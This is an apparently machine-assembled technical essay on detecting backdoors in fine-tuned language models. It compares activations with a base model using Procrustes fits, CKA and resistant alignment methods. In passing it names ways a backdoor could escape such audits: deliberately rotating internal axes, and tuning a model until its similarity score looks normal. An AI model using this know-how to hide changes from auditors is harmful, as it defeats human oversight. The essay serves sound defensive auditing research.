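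Biological knowledge can also be a reason to doubt the standard fit. *The Inappropriate Symmetries of Multivariate Statistical Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics* says the fit builds in symmetries that biologists would often benefit from breaking. In 21 rodents measured at eight ages, two landmarks on the roof of the skull depended on size much less than their distance from the centre would imply.

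Cardini and Verderame (2022), in *Procrustes Shape Cannot be Analyzed, Interpreted or Visualized one Landmark at a Time*, agree with Klingenberg. They consider every superimposition, including resistant ones, biologically arbitrary, and reject any landmark-by-landmark interpretation of the results.

Yet part of the intuition about Pinocchio's nose holds without superimposition. The eight points of the head have 28 distances between them. When the tip of the nose moves forward, the seven distances that involve it change and the other 21 stay the same. One can tell from this that the tip is the exception, but not whether the nose or the head moved. If half of the points moved by the same vector, the distances within each half would stay the same, and one could not tell from them which half had changed.

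### Fine-tuned models inherit their axes

Klingenberg and his critics write about organisms, so applying their arguments to language models is an inference. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and keeps the same axes, so the difference $y_i - x_i$ has a definite meaning without fitting an alignment first.

Klingenberg's point about tissue does not apply to language models either. Landmarks on a skull affect one another's positions through the bone between them, but a language model processes each comparison input separately, so adding or removing other inputs does not change $y_i - x_i$. An auditor can therefore identify which inputs' activations changed, at least relative to the base model.

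*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) tested whether the axes stay in place. It paired each axis of one model with an axis of the other so that the activations along paired axes correlated as strongly as possible, positively or negatively. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematical version, 96.2% of the axes were paired with the same axis in the other model. This rose to 100% for several pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, including SmolLM2-360M, the model in Kumar's experiment. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also matched its parent on every axis, but it matched Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining run, on only 0.2%.

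Fitting a rotation can make transfer between models worse. Sweeney transferred a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, from the Qwen2.5 base model to the math version. Its reconstruction error was 0.673 with the inherited axes and 1.115 after a fitted rotation. Sweeney also transferred a vector that steers the sentiment of the output, and there the rotation strengthened the effect in one direction of transfer and weakened it in the other.

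Benign drift can still be a reason to fit a map, but an auditor does not need one to make the two models comparable.

### Rotations that leave the output unchanged

Sharing a base model is not quite enough, because somebody can rotate a transformer's internal axes without changing what it does. Let $h$ be an activation in the residual stream, written as a row, and let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix. Suppose that a layer reads the stream through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes to it through $W_{\text{out}}$. Now replace

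$$h \to hR, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to R^\top W_{\text{in}}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}}R$$

The layer still receives $hRR^\top W_{\text{in}} = hW_{\text{in}}$, so it computes the same thing and adds a rotated version of its usual output to the rotated stream.

Between these steps, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation does not change an activation's length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(hR) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)R$. *ARO* (2026) points out that the computation stays exactly the same only if the token embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix share one $R$.

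RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and one has to fold these factors into the next weight matrix before rotating. Sweeney shows that if they stay in place, in general only reordering the axes and flipping their signs leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so treats one direction differently from the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite such a model in an equivalent RMSNorm form. After that, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), any orthogonal matrix gives a functionally equivalent model.

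Engineers already use these rotations. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models so they can run with 4-bit numbers, and *GLF-Q* (2026) applies a shared rotation when compressing vision models. An auditor could therefore receive a fine-tuned model whose axes no longer match those of its base, and someone who wanted to hide a change could rotate the axes on purpose.

Direct subtraction would then fail badly. The squared difference between an activation and its rotated copy is

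$$\lVert h - hR \rVert^2 = 2\lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,h \cdot (hR)$$

For a random rotation in 960 dimensions, the last term is usually close to zero, so the difference is about 1.4 times as long as the activation. This happens for every input, even if the two models behave identically.

### When the axes cannot be trusted

A rotated copy of a fine-tuned model still has a true alignment, because someone applied a particular rotation $R$ to it. Even if $R$ is no longer known, recovering it is an ordinary estimation problem. The same $R$ appears throughout the weights, so an auditor could try to estimate it from the token embeddings, where triggered inputs cannot distort the fit. This should work if fine-tuning barely changed the embeddings.

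Estimating the alignment from activations is less certain than using a record of the transformation, so an auditor who has a record should use it. Sweeney applied random reorderings and sign flips to the axes of copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned the copies separately for 1,500 steps, and then matched their final activations. On average, this recovered only 60.3% of the correspondences between axes, and the results varied widely between pairs.

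Klingenberg's objection applies to models from separate training runs, as it does to the carved figures. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) warns, as Williams and colleagues do, that a discrepancy between such models may be only a mismatch of axes. Sweeney proves that even knowing exactly what both models compute would not determine the alignment. A rule based only on the models' outputs must give the same answer for a model and for its relabelled copy, but the two need different maps.

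A fitted map can be useful without being the true one. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. A rotation predicted 14.6% of the variance in held-out activations, and a regularised linear map predicted 46.7%. Leaving the axes unchanged gave a worse prediction than using the mean. Truong and Phan aligned five small digit classifiers by a Procrustes fit and could still identify which network an output layer had come from in all 20 pairings. They note that the fit determines the rotation only in directions that the comparison inputs cover. If a trigger moves activations in a direction that none of those inputs cover, the map in that direction is arbitrary.

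So when an auditor has only a reference model from another family, her claim that certain inputs changed is relative to the map she fitted. Counting coordinates indicates how much freedom that map has. For Torcida's 35 landmarks in three dimensions, position, size and orientation account for 7 of 105 coordinates, or about 7%. For the 2,500 inputs in Kumar's evaluation set, with 960 numbers each, even a map that can only shift, rotate and rescale accounts for 461,281 of 2.4 million coordinates, or about 19%.

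## What a fitted map and a single similarity score do to a backdoor

A map with hundreds of thousands of adjustable parameters can reproduce a good part of a backdoor's effect. How much it reproduces depends on how common the trigger is and where the triggered activations lie relative to the others. The calculations below assume a simple backdoor that moves every triggered activation by the same vector $v$. They use made-up numbers, not measurements of a real model.

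### Ten triggered inputs among 10,000

Suppose an auditor runs both models on 10,000 inputs, 10 of which contain the trigger. The backdoor moves the activations of those 10 inputs by 8 units. Benign drift moves every activation by about 1 unit (root mean square), in directions unrelated to each other and to $v$.

The best shift is the mean displacement, $0.001 \times 8 = 0.008$. This is less than a hundredth of the distance drift has already moved each clean input, so the Pinocchio effect is present but far too small to matter.

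| After fitting a shift | Without the backdoor | With the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit of a typical clean input | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misfit of a typical triggered input | 1.00 | 8.05 |
| Mean misfit over all inputs | 1.00 | 1.007 |
| Mean squared misfit over all inputs | 1.00 | 1.064 |

An auditor who ranks the inputs by misfit will find the 10 triggered ones at the top, with about eight times the misfit of the rest. If she looks only at the mean squared misfit, she sees a rise of about 6%. To notice that rise, she would have to know the expected benign drift to within a few percent, which she can't know because drift depends on the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps. A clean fine-tuning run with 3% more drift would produce the same rise.

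The average becomes less sensitive to the backdoor as the trigger gets rarer. With one triggered input in 100,000, the mean squared misfit rises by 0.06%, although the misfit on the triggered input is still about 8. At the original rate of one in 1,000, the backdoor would have to move activations by about 32 units to double the mean squared misfit.

Ranking also has a weakness, because it depends on the largest benign misfits rather than the typical one. If one clean input in a thousand drifts by 8 units, the top 20 will contain about 10 triggered and 10 clean inputs. The auditor can still read all 20 and look for features that some of them share.

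### How a rotation absorbs a change

A shift moves every activation by the same amount, whereas a rotation moves each one by an amount that depends on its position. A rotation can therefore move the triggered activations to their new positions while barely moving the others. This absorption leaves the auditor with no large misfits to rank.

Let $Y = X + E$, with $X$ and $Y$ centred, so that row $i$ of $E$ is the displacement of input $i$. The Procrustes fit takes the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = USV^\top$ and sets $Q = UV^\top$. Then $Q^\top X^\top Y = VSV^\top$, so the best rotation makes $Q^\top X^\top Y$ symmetric. *Embedding-Based Interpolation on the Special Orthogonal Group* (Gawlik and Leok, 2016) states the same fact in terms of the polar decomposition, which factors a matrix into an orthogonal matrix and a symmetric one. The orthogonal factor is the orthogonal matrix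 closest to the original.

If the displacements are small, $Q$ is close to the identity and one can write $Q \approx I + A$. The matrix $A$ is antisymmetric, meaning that $A^\top = -A$, and its entry $A_{ij}$ is the angle in radians by which the fit turns axis $i$ towards axis $j$. Substituting this into the symmetry condition and dropping products of small quantities leaves

$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = X^\top E - E^\top X, \qquad \Sigma = X^\top X$$

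This is a Lyapunov equation. *Fast Differentiable SVD on GPU via Polar Decomposition* (2026) arrives at one for the derivative of the polar decomposition and notes that it reduces to separate equations for the entries once one knows the eigenvectors. Here, that means using the principal directions of the base model's activations as axes. Let $s_i$ be the variance of the activations along axis $i$, and let $\mu$ be the mean activation of the triggered inputs in the base model, measured from the mean of all inputs. Only the triggered rows of $E$ differ from zero, so $X^\top E = n\varepsilon\,\mu v^\top$. Dividing everything by $n$ gives

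$$A_{ij} = \frac{\varepsilon\,(\mu_i v_j - v_i \mu_j)}{s_i + s_j}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the triggered inputs turn the fitted map. It grows with their number, their distance from the centre and the size of the change. The denominator measures how strongly the other inputs limit that turn. If many of them vary along either axis, turning that axis would misalign many of them, so the best fit turns it less.

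### A rare change that vanishes and one that does not

In a simple example with two axes, the base model already separates triggered inputs from the others by 10 units along the trigger axis. The backdoor then moves the triggered inputs by 1 unit along the second axis, which no input used before. One input in a thousand contains the trigger, and the example leaves out benign drift.

If the clean inputs have a variance of 4 along the trigger axis, the triggered ones raise the total to about 4.1. The fit turns the trigger axis towards the new one by $0.001 \times 10 \times 1 / 4.1 = 0.0024$ radians. At a distance of 10 units, this turn moves an activation by 0.024 units, so the rotation absorbs about 2% of the change and leaves the rest as misfit.

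If only the triggered inputs use the trigger axis, the variance along it is $0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.1$. The angle becomes $0.01/0.1 = 0.1$ radians, and the rotation moves a triggered activation by $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ unit, which to first order is the whole change. The trigger's share $\varepsilon$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the trigger's rarity makes no difference. A misfit of about 0.05 remains because a rotation cannot change lengths, and the triggered activation has grown from 10 units to $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.05$. The clean inputs have nothing on either axis, so the rotation does not move them.

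In this example, the share that the rotation absorbs equals the triggered inputs' share of the variance on the two axes. It is one half when the clean inputs contribute a variance of 0.1, which is a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with the triggered inputs' distance of 10.

The table adds the trigger share of Kumar's evaluation set, where one input in five is triggered.

| Clean variance on the trigger axis | Trigger share | Misfit of triggered inputs | Misfit of clean inputs (root mean square) |
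|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The second row should worry an auditor using a balanced test set. Clean inputs vary normally along the trigger axis, but triggered inputs make up a fifth of the data and lie five standard deviations away from the clean ones. The shift removes 0.2 of the displacement and the rotation removes another 0.67. The triggered inputs are then no further from their partners than many clean inputs are, so ranking by misfit no longer separates the two groups. When the trigger is common in the comparison inputs, the change is easy to sample, but the fitted map can also absorb it easily.

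How close real models come to the third row is an empirical question. A model can react to a trigger only if its activations differ somewhere between triggered and untriggered inputs, so some trigger axis must exist. Clean text is less likely to avoid this axis entirely. In Kumar's model, for example, the difference between a context with 2024 and one with 2023 probably lies partly along directions also used for other numbers and dates. Real displacements also vary from input to input, and a rotation absorbs only the part that it can predict from the base model's activation.

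When the map absorbs a change, the change shows up in the map instead of the misfits. In the third row, $Q$ turns one plane by nearly 6 degrees. An auditor who compares a fine-tuned model with its own base could look for such turns, since the axes should otherwise stay in place. But features also rotate during harmless fine-tuning, so a turn alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. The auditor can keep the map from absorbing the backdoor by fitting it on inputs without the trigger, as Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) did for face recognition in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*.

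### Why an unrestricted linear map absorbs more

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, arranges the usual families of maps so that each contains the one before it, from reorderings of the axes to rotations and reflections, then invertible linear maps, then affine maps, which add a shift. A larger family always fits at least as well as one it contains, and some of the improvement can come from reproducing the backdoor.

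The least-squares linear map is $W = \Sigma^{-1}X^\top Y$. With the same displacements as before, it differs from the identity by

$$(W - I)_{ij} = \frac{\varepsilon\,\mu_i v_j}{s_i}$$

The denominator does not include $s_j$, the variance of the new axis, which receives the change. A rotation that turns the trigger axis towards the new axis must also turn the new axis away from the trigger axis, so clean inputs that vary along either axis limit the rotation. A linear map can send the trigger axis into the new axis without changing the new axis. If clean inputs have a variance of 4 along the new axis and none along the trigger axis, a rotation absorbs about 2% of the change, while a linear map absorbs all of it.

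If the backdoor only lengthens the triggered activations, so that $v$ points the same way as $\mu$, the numerator in the formula for the rotation is zero and the rotation absorbs none of the change. A linear map can also stretch that axis, which reproduces the lengthening. It would also remove the misfit of 0.05 that the rotation had to leave.

When there are few inputs, a fitted map can also reproduce part of a change simply because it has many free parameters. On average, a linear map fitted to $n$ inputs with activations of width $d$ reproduces a share $d/n$ of any change, even one unrelated to the base model's activations. For activations of 960 numbers, this is about 10% with 10,000 inputs and 38% with the 2,500 in Kumar's evaluation set. With 960 inputs or fewer, the map can normally reproduce the whole change, so every misfit is zero whatever the fine-tuning did. Klabunde and colleagues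 report that Kornblith and colleagues raised a similar objection to scores that ignore all invertible linear maps. Once the width exceeds the number of inputs, such scores treat all full-rank representations as equivalent.

An auditor who needs a linear map can reduce how much of a backdoor it absorbs by penalising departures from the identity, which is the natural choice because a base model and its fine-tuned version share their axes. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ replaces $s_i$ in the formula with $s_i + \lambda$. This hardly affects axes with a large variance, but on an axis with a variance of 0.1 that only the triggered inputs use, a penalty of 1 reduces the absorbed share from 100% to 9%. However, the map will also absorb less of the benign drift on rarely used axes.

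### Two scores that reduce a comparison to one number

Many comparisons of networks never look at the misfits of single inputs. They report one number per pair of layers.

The Procrustes distance is the total squared misfit after the best rotation. From the derivation of the Procrustes fit, this equals

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \lVert X \rVert^2 + \lVert Y \rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*$$

where $\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Researchers often centre both sets and scale them to a total size of 1 first, which puts the distance between 0 and 2. Some take its square root.

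Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitted map. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For each model, one computes a table of the inner products between the activations of all pairs of inputs, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, treated as long vectors. It can also be written with the smaller matrices used above:

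$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the activations agree up to a shift, a rotation and a change of scale.

Applying both scores to the 10,000 inputs also requires an assumption about how widely the activations are spread. Suppose the base model's activations spread evenly over 50 directions, with a variance of 8 in each. Their total variance is then 400, so a typical activation is 20 units from the mean. The backdoor moves 10 of the activations by 8 units along a new direction, which creates a variance of only $0.001 \times 8^2 = 0.064$ there.

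| Change between the models | Procrustes distance | Fall in CKA below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 0.00016 | 0.0000006 |
| Benign drift only | 0.0025 | 0.00013 |

The harmless drift changes the Procrustes distance about 16 times as much as the backdoor does, and CKA about 200 times as much. The Procrustes distance due to the backdoor is roughly the variance it adds as a share of the total, $0.064/400$. CKA uses squared variances, which makes the backdoor's small contribution much smaller, so CKA falls by about $0.064^2/(2 \times 50 \times 8^2)$. If a few directions held most of the variance, the sum of squares in the denominator would be larger and CKA would fall even less.

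*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this difference in general. When one principal component changes, CKA's response grows with the square of that component's variance, while the response of a score closely related to the Procrustes distance grows in proportion to the variance. A related version of CKA, computed from the distances between inputs, is similarly insensitive to noise. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), if small random errors in the distances are measured as a fraction of the distances' overall spread, they lower the score by half the square of that fraction, so errors of 10% lower it by only 0.005.

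### Deleting principal components from BERT

The standard experimental demonstration of this weakness comes from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt's *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They deleted the principal components of activations from BERT, an early language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest, and used several similarity scores to compare what was left with the original. A deletion counted as detectable once it produced a larger difference than the one between two BERT models that had started from different random weights. To see whether the deleted components mattered, they also trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. With all components present, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

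| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable (last layer) | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA is a weighted average of the correlations between the two models' best-matched directions. Ding and colleagues concluded that CKA fails to detect changes outside the top 10 principal components. They explain this with a special case in which two sets of activations have the same principal directions and differ only in how far they extend along each. The Procrustes distance then adds up the squared differences between these extents, while CKA multiplies the two squared extents along each direction, so the largest extents dominate its score.

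Unlike a backdoor, deleting a component in the experiment changes the activations of nearly all inputs. But a change that affects only one input in a thousand resembles a change in one of the small components, because it adds little variance in any direction, however large it is for that input.

PWCCA was the most sensitive score in this test, but it was just as sensitive to harmless differences. By this score, layer 7 of one BERT model differed more from layer 7 of another model with different starting weights than from any other layer in its own model. An auditor using such a score would flag every model, with or without a backdoor.

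Ding and colleagues got a more encouraging result with 100 BERT models that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on a set of misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Similarity scores computed only on the ordinary sentences still correlated with these differences in accuracy, at 0.55 for the Procrustes distance, 0.46 for CKA and 0.57 for PWCCA. In a harder test, where the models also differed in their pretraining, no correlation exceeded 0.25. A difference in behaviour can therefore leave some trace on inputs that do not provoke it. However, the fine-tuned models had general differences in how they process language, which probably affect most sentences, whereas a backdoor is meant to be inactive without its trigger.

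Ding and colleagues suggested building models with known backdoors to check whether interpretability tools reveal them. They meant the test for tools that explain individual predictions, but it suits similarity scores just as well.

### High scores without the relevant information

Cloos and colleagues found a similar result by optimising similarity scores directly. They adjusted random numbers until they matched recordings from monkeys' brains according to a chosen score, then checked whether one could read the monkey's task, such as attending to colour or to motion, from the adjusted numbers. In one of the five sets of recordings, CKA came close to 1 while the numbers still carried less information about the task than the recordings did. When they optimised CKA, the numbers matched the direction with the largest variance first and matched directions with less variance only when the score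 was already high. With a Procrustes score, the numbers matched those directions much earlier.

They also found no single value that counts as a good score. For one set of recordings, the scores at which the numbers carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the method. A Procrustes score of 0.5 could be enough for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8. An auditor learns little from a similarity of 0.99 between a fine-tuned model and its base unless she also knows what score harmless fine-tuning would have produced.

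Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) give a geometric example of the same insensitivity to local changes in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. They put inputs into two distant clusters and shuffle the points inside one. As the distance between the clusters grows, CKA tends to 1, even though the shuffled cluster has lost its internal arrangement. A code model's activations might cluster by programming language, for example, and CKA could miss a backdoor that rearranges the activations inside one cluster.

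### When a few inputs dominate the score

CKA can also make the opposite error and give a low score to two sets of activations that differ in only a few points. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that if some points in a copy of a set of activations are moved further and further in one direction, the CKA between the copy and the original approaches a limit that is usually small, and smallest when only one point moves. In the example with 50 directions, moving the activation of one typical input out of 10,000 far enough lowers CKA to 0.0007, although the other 9,999 activations are identical in both sets.

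If 10 of the 10,000 inputs move, as in the backdoor example, they must move about 313 units before CKA falls to 0.5. That is nearly 16 times the typical distance of an activation from the mean. When they moved 8 units, the first six decimal places of the score did not change. CKA therefore barely changes when a few inputs move a moderate distance but drops sharply when they move extremely far, because squaring makes small contributions negligible and very large ones dominant.

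Such extremes occur in practice. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced a block pattern in the CKA scores of large networks to a few dominant data points. Davari and colleagues also showed that one can raise or lower the CKA between two networks considerably without much change in what the networks do. Someone who plants a backdoor could therefore adjust the model until its score looks normal.

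Soares and colleagues propose a score that no small group of inputs can dominate. It is the share of input triples for which both models agree on whether the first input is closer to the second or to the third. They moved 2% of the points in two data sets, one artificial and one from an image model, by increasing amounts. CKA fell almost to zero, while their score stayed near 0.94 on the artificial data, the lowest value possible when only 2% of the points move.

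This robustness is a drawback for finding backdoors, because the score mostly reflects inputs that don't contain the trigger. Only comparisons that involve a displaced point can change. If 10 inputs out of 10,000 contain the trigger, only 0.3% of the comparisons involve any of them, so the backdoor can lower the score by at most 0.003, however far it moves their activations.

### How many inputs, and how much noise

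The number of comparison inputs affects a score even if none of them contains a trigger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two unrelated sets of activations get a CKA above zero, which grows roughly with the width divided by the number of inputs. Procrustes-type scores have the same problem. If activations of width 960 varied equally in all directions, two unrelated models would have a CKA of about 0.28 on Kumar's 2,500 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, which lowers these figures. In experiments by Soares and colleagues, scores for unrelated random data covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, depending on the number of points and dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a version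 of CKA that corrects for this bias.

Gröger and colleagues remove the bias by shuffling. They pair each activation from one model with the other model's activation on a randomly chosen input, compute the score, and repeat this many times. They then count only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. This is a good test of whether two models have anything in common, but an auditor comparing a fine-tuned model with its base already knows that they do. The result would be overwhelmingly significant with or without a backdoor. The correction is more useful when her only reference is a model from another family.

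They also warn against comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the highest score, because that score rises with the number of pairs, even for unrelated models. Two models with 32 layers each, like Kumar's, give 1,024 pairs. The highest score can also miss a backdoor, because it comes from the layers that agree best and the backdoor may act in others.

Noise in the training data changes the baseline as well. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task and measured how well neighbouring inputs in one network predicted neighbours in the other. Alignment rose as the noise fell. It did not rise steadily with the amount of training data, and was lowest near the point where the network has just enough capacity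 to fit all its training examples exactly. For a simple linear network with more training examples than input dimensions, they derived the correlation between what the two copies learn:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}$$

SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training data, and $\alpha$ is the number of training examples per input dimension. With an SNR of 10, the correlation is 0.91 at $\alpha = 2$ and only 0.5 at $\alpha = 1.1$. Two models without backdoors can therefore differ greatly because of chance differences in their training data. Umar and Laio studied networks trained separately from scratch, so their figures do not apply to a model and its fine-tuned version. They are still loosely relevant to an auditor with an unrelated reference model, who would have to find a small difference on top of a large and unpredictable one.

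### Using a score where the backdoor is active

A pooled score can still reveal a backdoor if the inputs are chosen to expose it. *Lie Detector* (2025) does this with CKA. It searches for inputs on which two models' representations differ as much as possible, which helps reconstruct the trigger, and then compares the models on inputs that activate the backdoor. In the example with 50 directions, raising the share of inputs with the trigger from one in a thousand to one half increases the drop in CKA from 0.0000006 to 0.04.

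Putting the trigger in every input would not necessarily help. If all activations moved by the same $v$, centring would remove the change and CKA would be 1. CKA can detect a backdoor on such a set only because real backdoors move different inputs differently, for instance by drawing them all towards the same output.

*Lie Detector* justifies its choice of score with a theorem linking higher CKA to closer agreement in behaviour. As a general rule, this is hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' results on deleted components or Davari and colleagues' results on manipulated scores. Klabunde and colleagues say that one generally cannot expect similarity in activations to correlate with similarity in outputs. If two models behave very differently on some inputs, their activations on those inputs must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes from the final layer alone. But that difference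 need not affect a score computed on other inputs.

The survey also describes computing the cosine between each activation and its partner after a Procrustes fit, then either averaging the cosines or examining their distribution. For the 10,000 inputs, if the fit absorbs none of the backdoor's change, the cosine is about 0.999 for a clean input and 0.93 for a triggered one, while the average falls by only 0.00007. Both results come from the same computation, so an auditor can keep the individual values and still report the average.

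## Fits that resist outliers

When many of the comparison inputs contain the trigger, their activations pull the least-squares shift and rotation toward them. A resistant fit, which a minority of strongly displaced points cannot pull far, should prevent this. Statisticians have designed several, mostly to align drawings and skulls. They differ in breakdown point (the share of outliers they can tolerate) and in how much computation they need, and some cannot handle 960-dimensional activations.

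### Repeated medians

Siegel and Benson's fit for flat drawings works with pairs of landmarks. The segment between two landmarks has a length and a direction in each drawing, so every pair $(i, j)$ gives its own estimate $\theta_{ij}$ of the angle between the drawings. The fit takes the median over all partners $j$ of each landmark, and then the median of those medians:

$$\hat\theta = \operatorname*{med}_i \Big( \operatorname*{med}_{j \neq i}\, \theta_{ij} \Big)$$

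It finds the scale factor the same way, then sets the shift in each coordinate to the median of the remaining displacements.

A single median over all pairs would tolerate fewer moved landmarks than nested medians do. A pair gives the correct angle only if neither of its landmarks has moved. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the landmarks has moved, about $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ of the pairs are unaffected, which is less than half once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 29%. With nested medians, an unmoved landmark gets the correct angle as long as most of its partners are unmoved, and the outer median is correct as long as most landmarks are unmoved, so the breakdown point is almost 50%. On the eight-point head, six of the seven segments from each unmoved point are unchanged, so the fit neither rotates nor enlarges the head, and the whole misfit of 8 stays at the nose.

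In three dimensions, two landmarks do not fix a rotation, because the figure can still spin around the line through them. Dennis Slice therefore used triplets of landmarks in 1996. Torcida and colleagues returned to pairs by forming a triangle from each pair and the origin. They compute the rotation that aligns each triangle with its counterpart, write it as an axis and an angle, and take repeated medians of both. With 35 landmarks, there are 595 pairs instead of 6,545 triplets, and for $n$ landmarks the computing time grows with $n^2$ instead of $n^3$.

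This approach does not extend to language models. A rotation in 960 dimensions has 460,320 angles, and determining them all takes about 960 inputs. There are too many groups of 960 inputs to list, and taking the median of each matrix entry generally does not produce a rotation.

### Fits to small random subsets

Another way to reach a breakdown point of almost 50% is the least median of squares, which minimises the median of the squared misfits and so ignores how large the worst half are. *Resistant GPA algorithms based on the M and LMS estimation* (Hyun, Lee and Choi, 2018) describes how Dryden and Walker adapted this method to shapes in 1999. There is no formula for the solution. One practical algorithm repeatedly fits a few randomly drawn points and keeps the fit with the lowest median misfit over all the points. It succeeds if at least one draw contains no moved point.

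In two dimensions, a fit needs only two points per draw. If a fifth of the points have moved, 64% of draws contain no moved points, and five draws give a 99% chance of at least one such draw. When activations have 960 numbers, a draw needs about 960 inputs. If a fifth of the inputs contain the trigger, the chance that a draw contains none of them is $0.8^{960}$, or about $10^{-93}$. If only one input in a thousand contains it, the chance is 38%, and ten draws are enough. The method is therefore practical when the trigger is rare, but in that case least squares hardly spreads the change anyway. Even with a rare trigger, a map fitted to 960 inputs would closely match the benign drift in those inputs and fit the others badly.

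### Reweighting

Verboon and Heiser (1992), in *Resistant orthogonal procrustes analysis*, kept the least-squares machinery and changed the weights. Their method repeats a weighted Procrustes fit:

1. Fit all the points with a weight of 1 each.
2. Compute the misfit $r_i$ of every point.
3. Lower the weights of points with large misfits. Huber's rule leaves $w_i = 1$ up to a chosen limit $c$ and sets $w_i = c/r_i$ beyond it. The biweight sets $w_i = (1 - r_i^2/c^2)^2$ up to the limit and zero beyond it.
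4. Subtract the weighted means, compute the singular value decomposition of $X^\top W Y$, where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of weights, and take $Q = UV^\top$ as before.
5. Return to step 2 until the fit stops changing.

Hyun and colleagues give the formulas for fitting the shift and scale factor as well.

When one of eight points moves by 8 units, the least-squares shift is 1. Under Huber's rule with $c = 1$, the moved point has no more influence on the fit than a point 1 unit away, and the shift is $1/7$. The misfits are then 7.86 at the moved point and 0.14 elsewhere, compared with 7 and 1 under least squares. The biweight with $c = 4$ gives the moved point a weight of zero after the first fit, so the next fit has no shift. More generally, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the points moves far in one direction and the rest don't move, Huber's rule leaves a shift of $c\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.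 For the trigger share of Kumar's evaluation set and a displacement of 8 units, this is 0.25, compared with 1.6 under least squares. A triggered input then has 31 times the misfit of an untriggered one, rather than 4 times.

Hyun and colleagues tested a version that reweights whole shapes on 30 handwritten threes, eight of which were artificial outliers. After a least-squares fit to the average shape, the outliers had misfits of 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the worst-fitting genuine digit. Reweighting widened the gap, giving misfits of 1.28 for the outliers and 0.59 for the worst-fitting genuine digit. The outliers ended with weights of 0.13, and the genuine digits with 0.48 to 0.81.

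Each round takes little more computation than one ordinary Procrustes fit. With 10,000 inputs and activations of 960 numbers, forming $X^\top W Y$ takes about 9 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in seconds. Kiers proposed a better algorithm in 1997. *An improved majorization algorithm for Robust Procrustes analysis* (2005) presented another, which was faster in simulations and almost always found better solutions.

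### Minimising plain distances

An auditor can also minimize the sum of the misfits instead of the sum of their squares. *L1 Generalized Procrustes 2D Shape Alignment* (Larsen, 2008) turns a closely related problem into a linear programme, a standard type of problem for which software is guaranteed to find the best solution. The method approximates the distance between two points, to within 1.7% in any direction, by adding up horizontal and vertical differences in three coordinate systems, each rotated 30 degrees from the last. In a test with photographs of a hand whose thumb moved, this fit showed only the thumb moving, while least squares also rotated and resized the hand.

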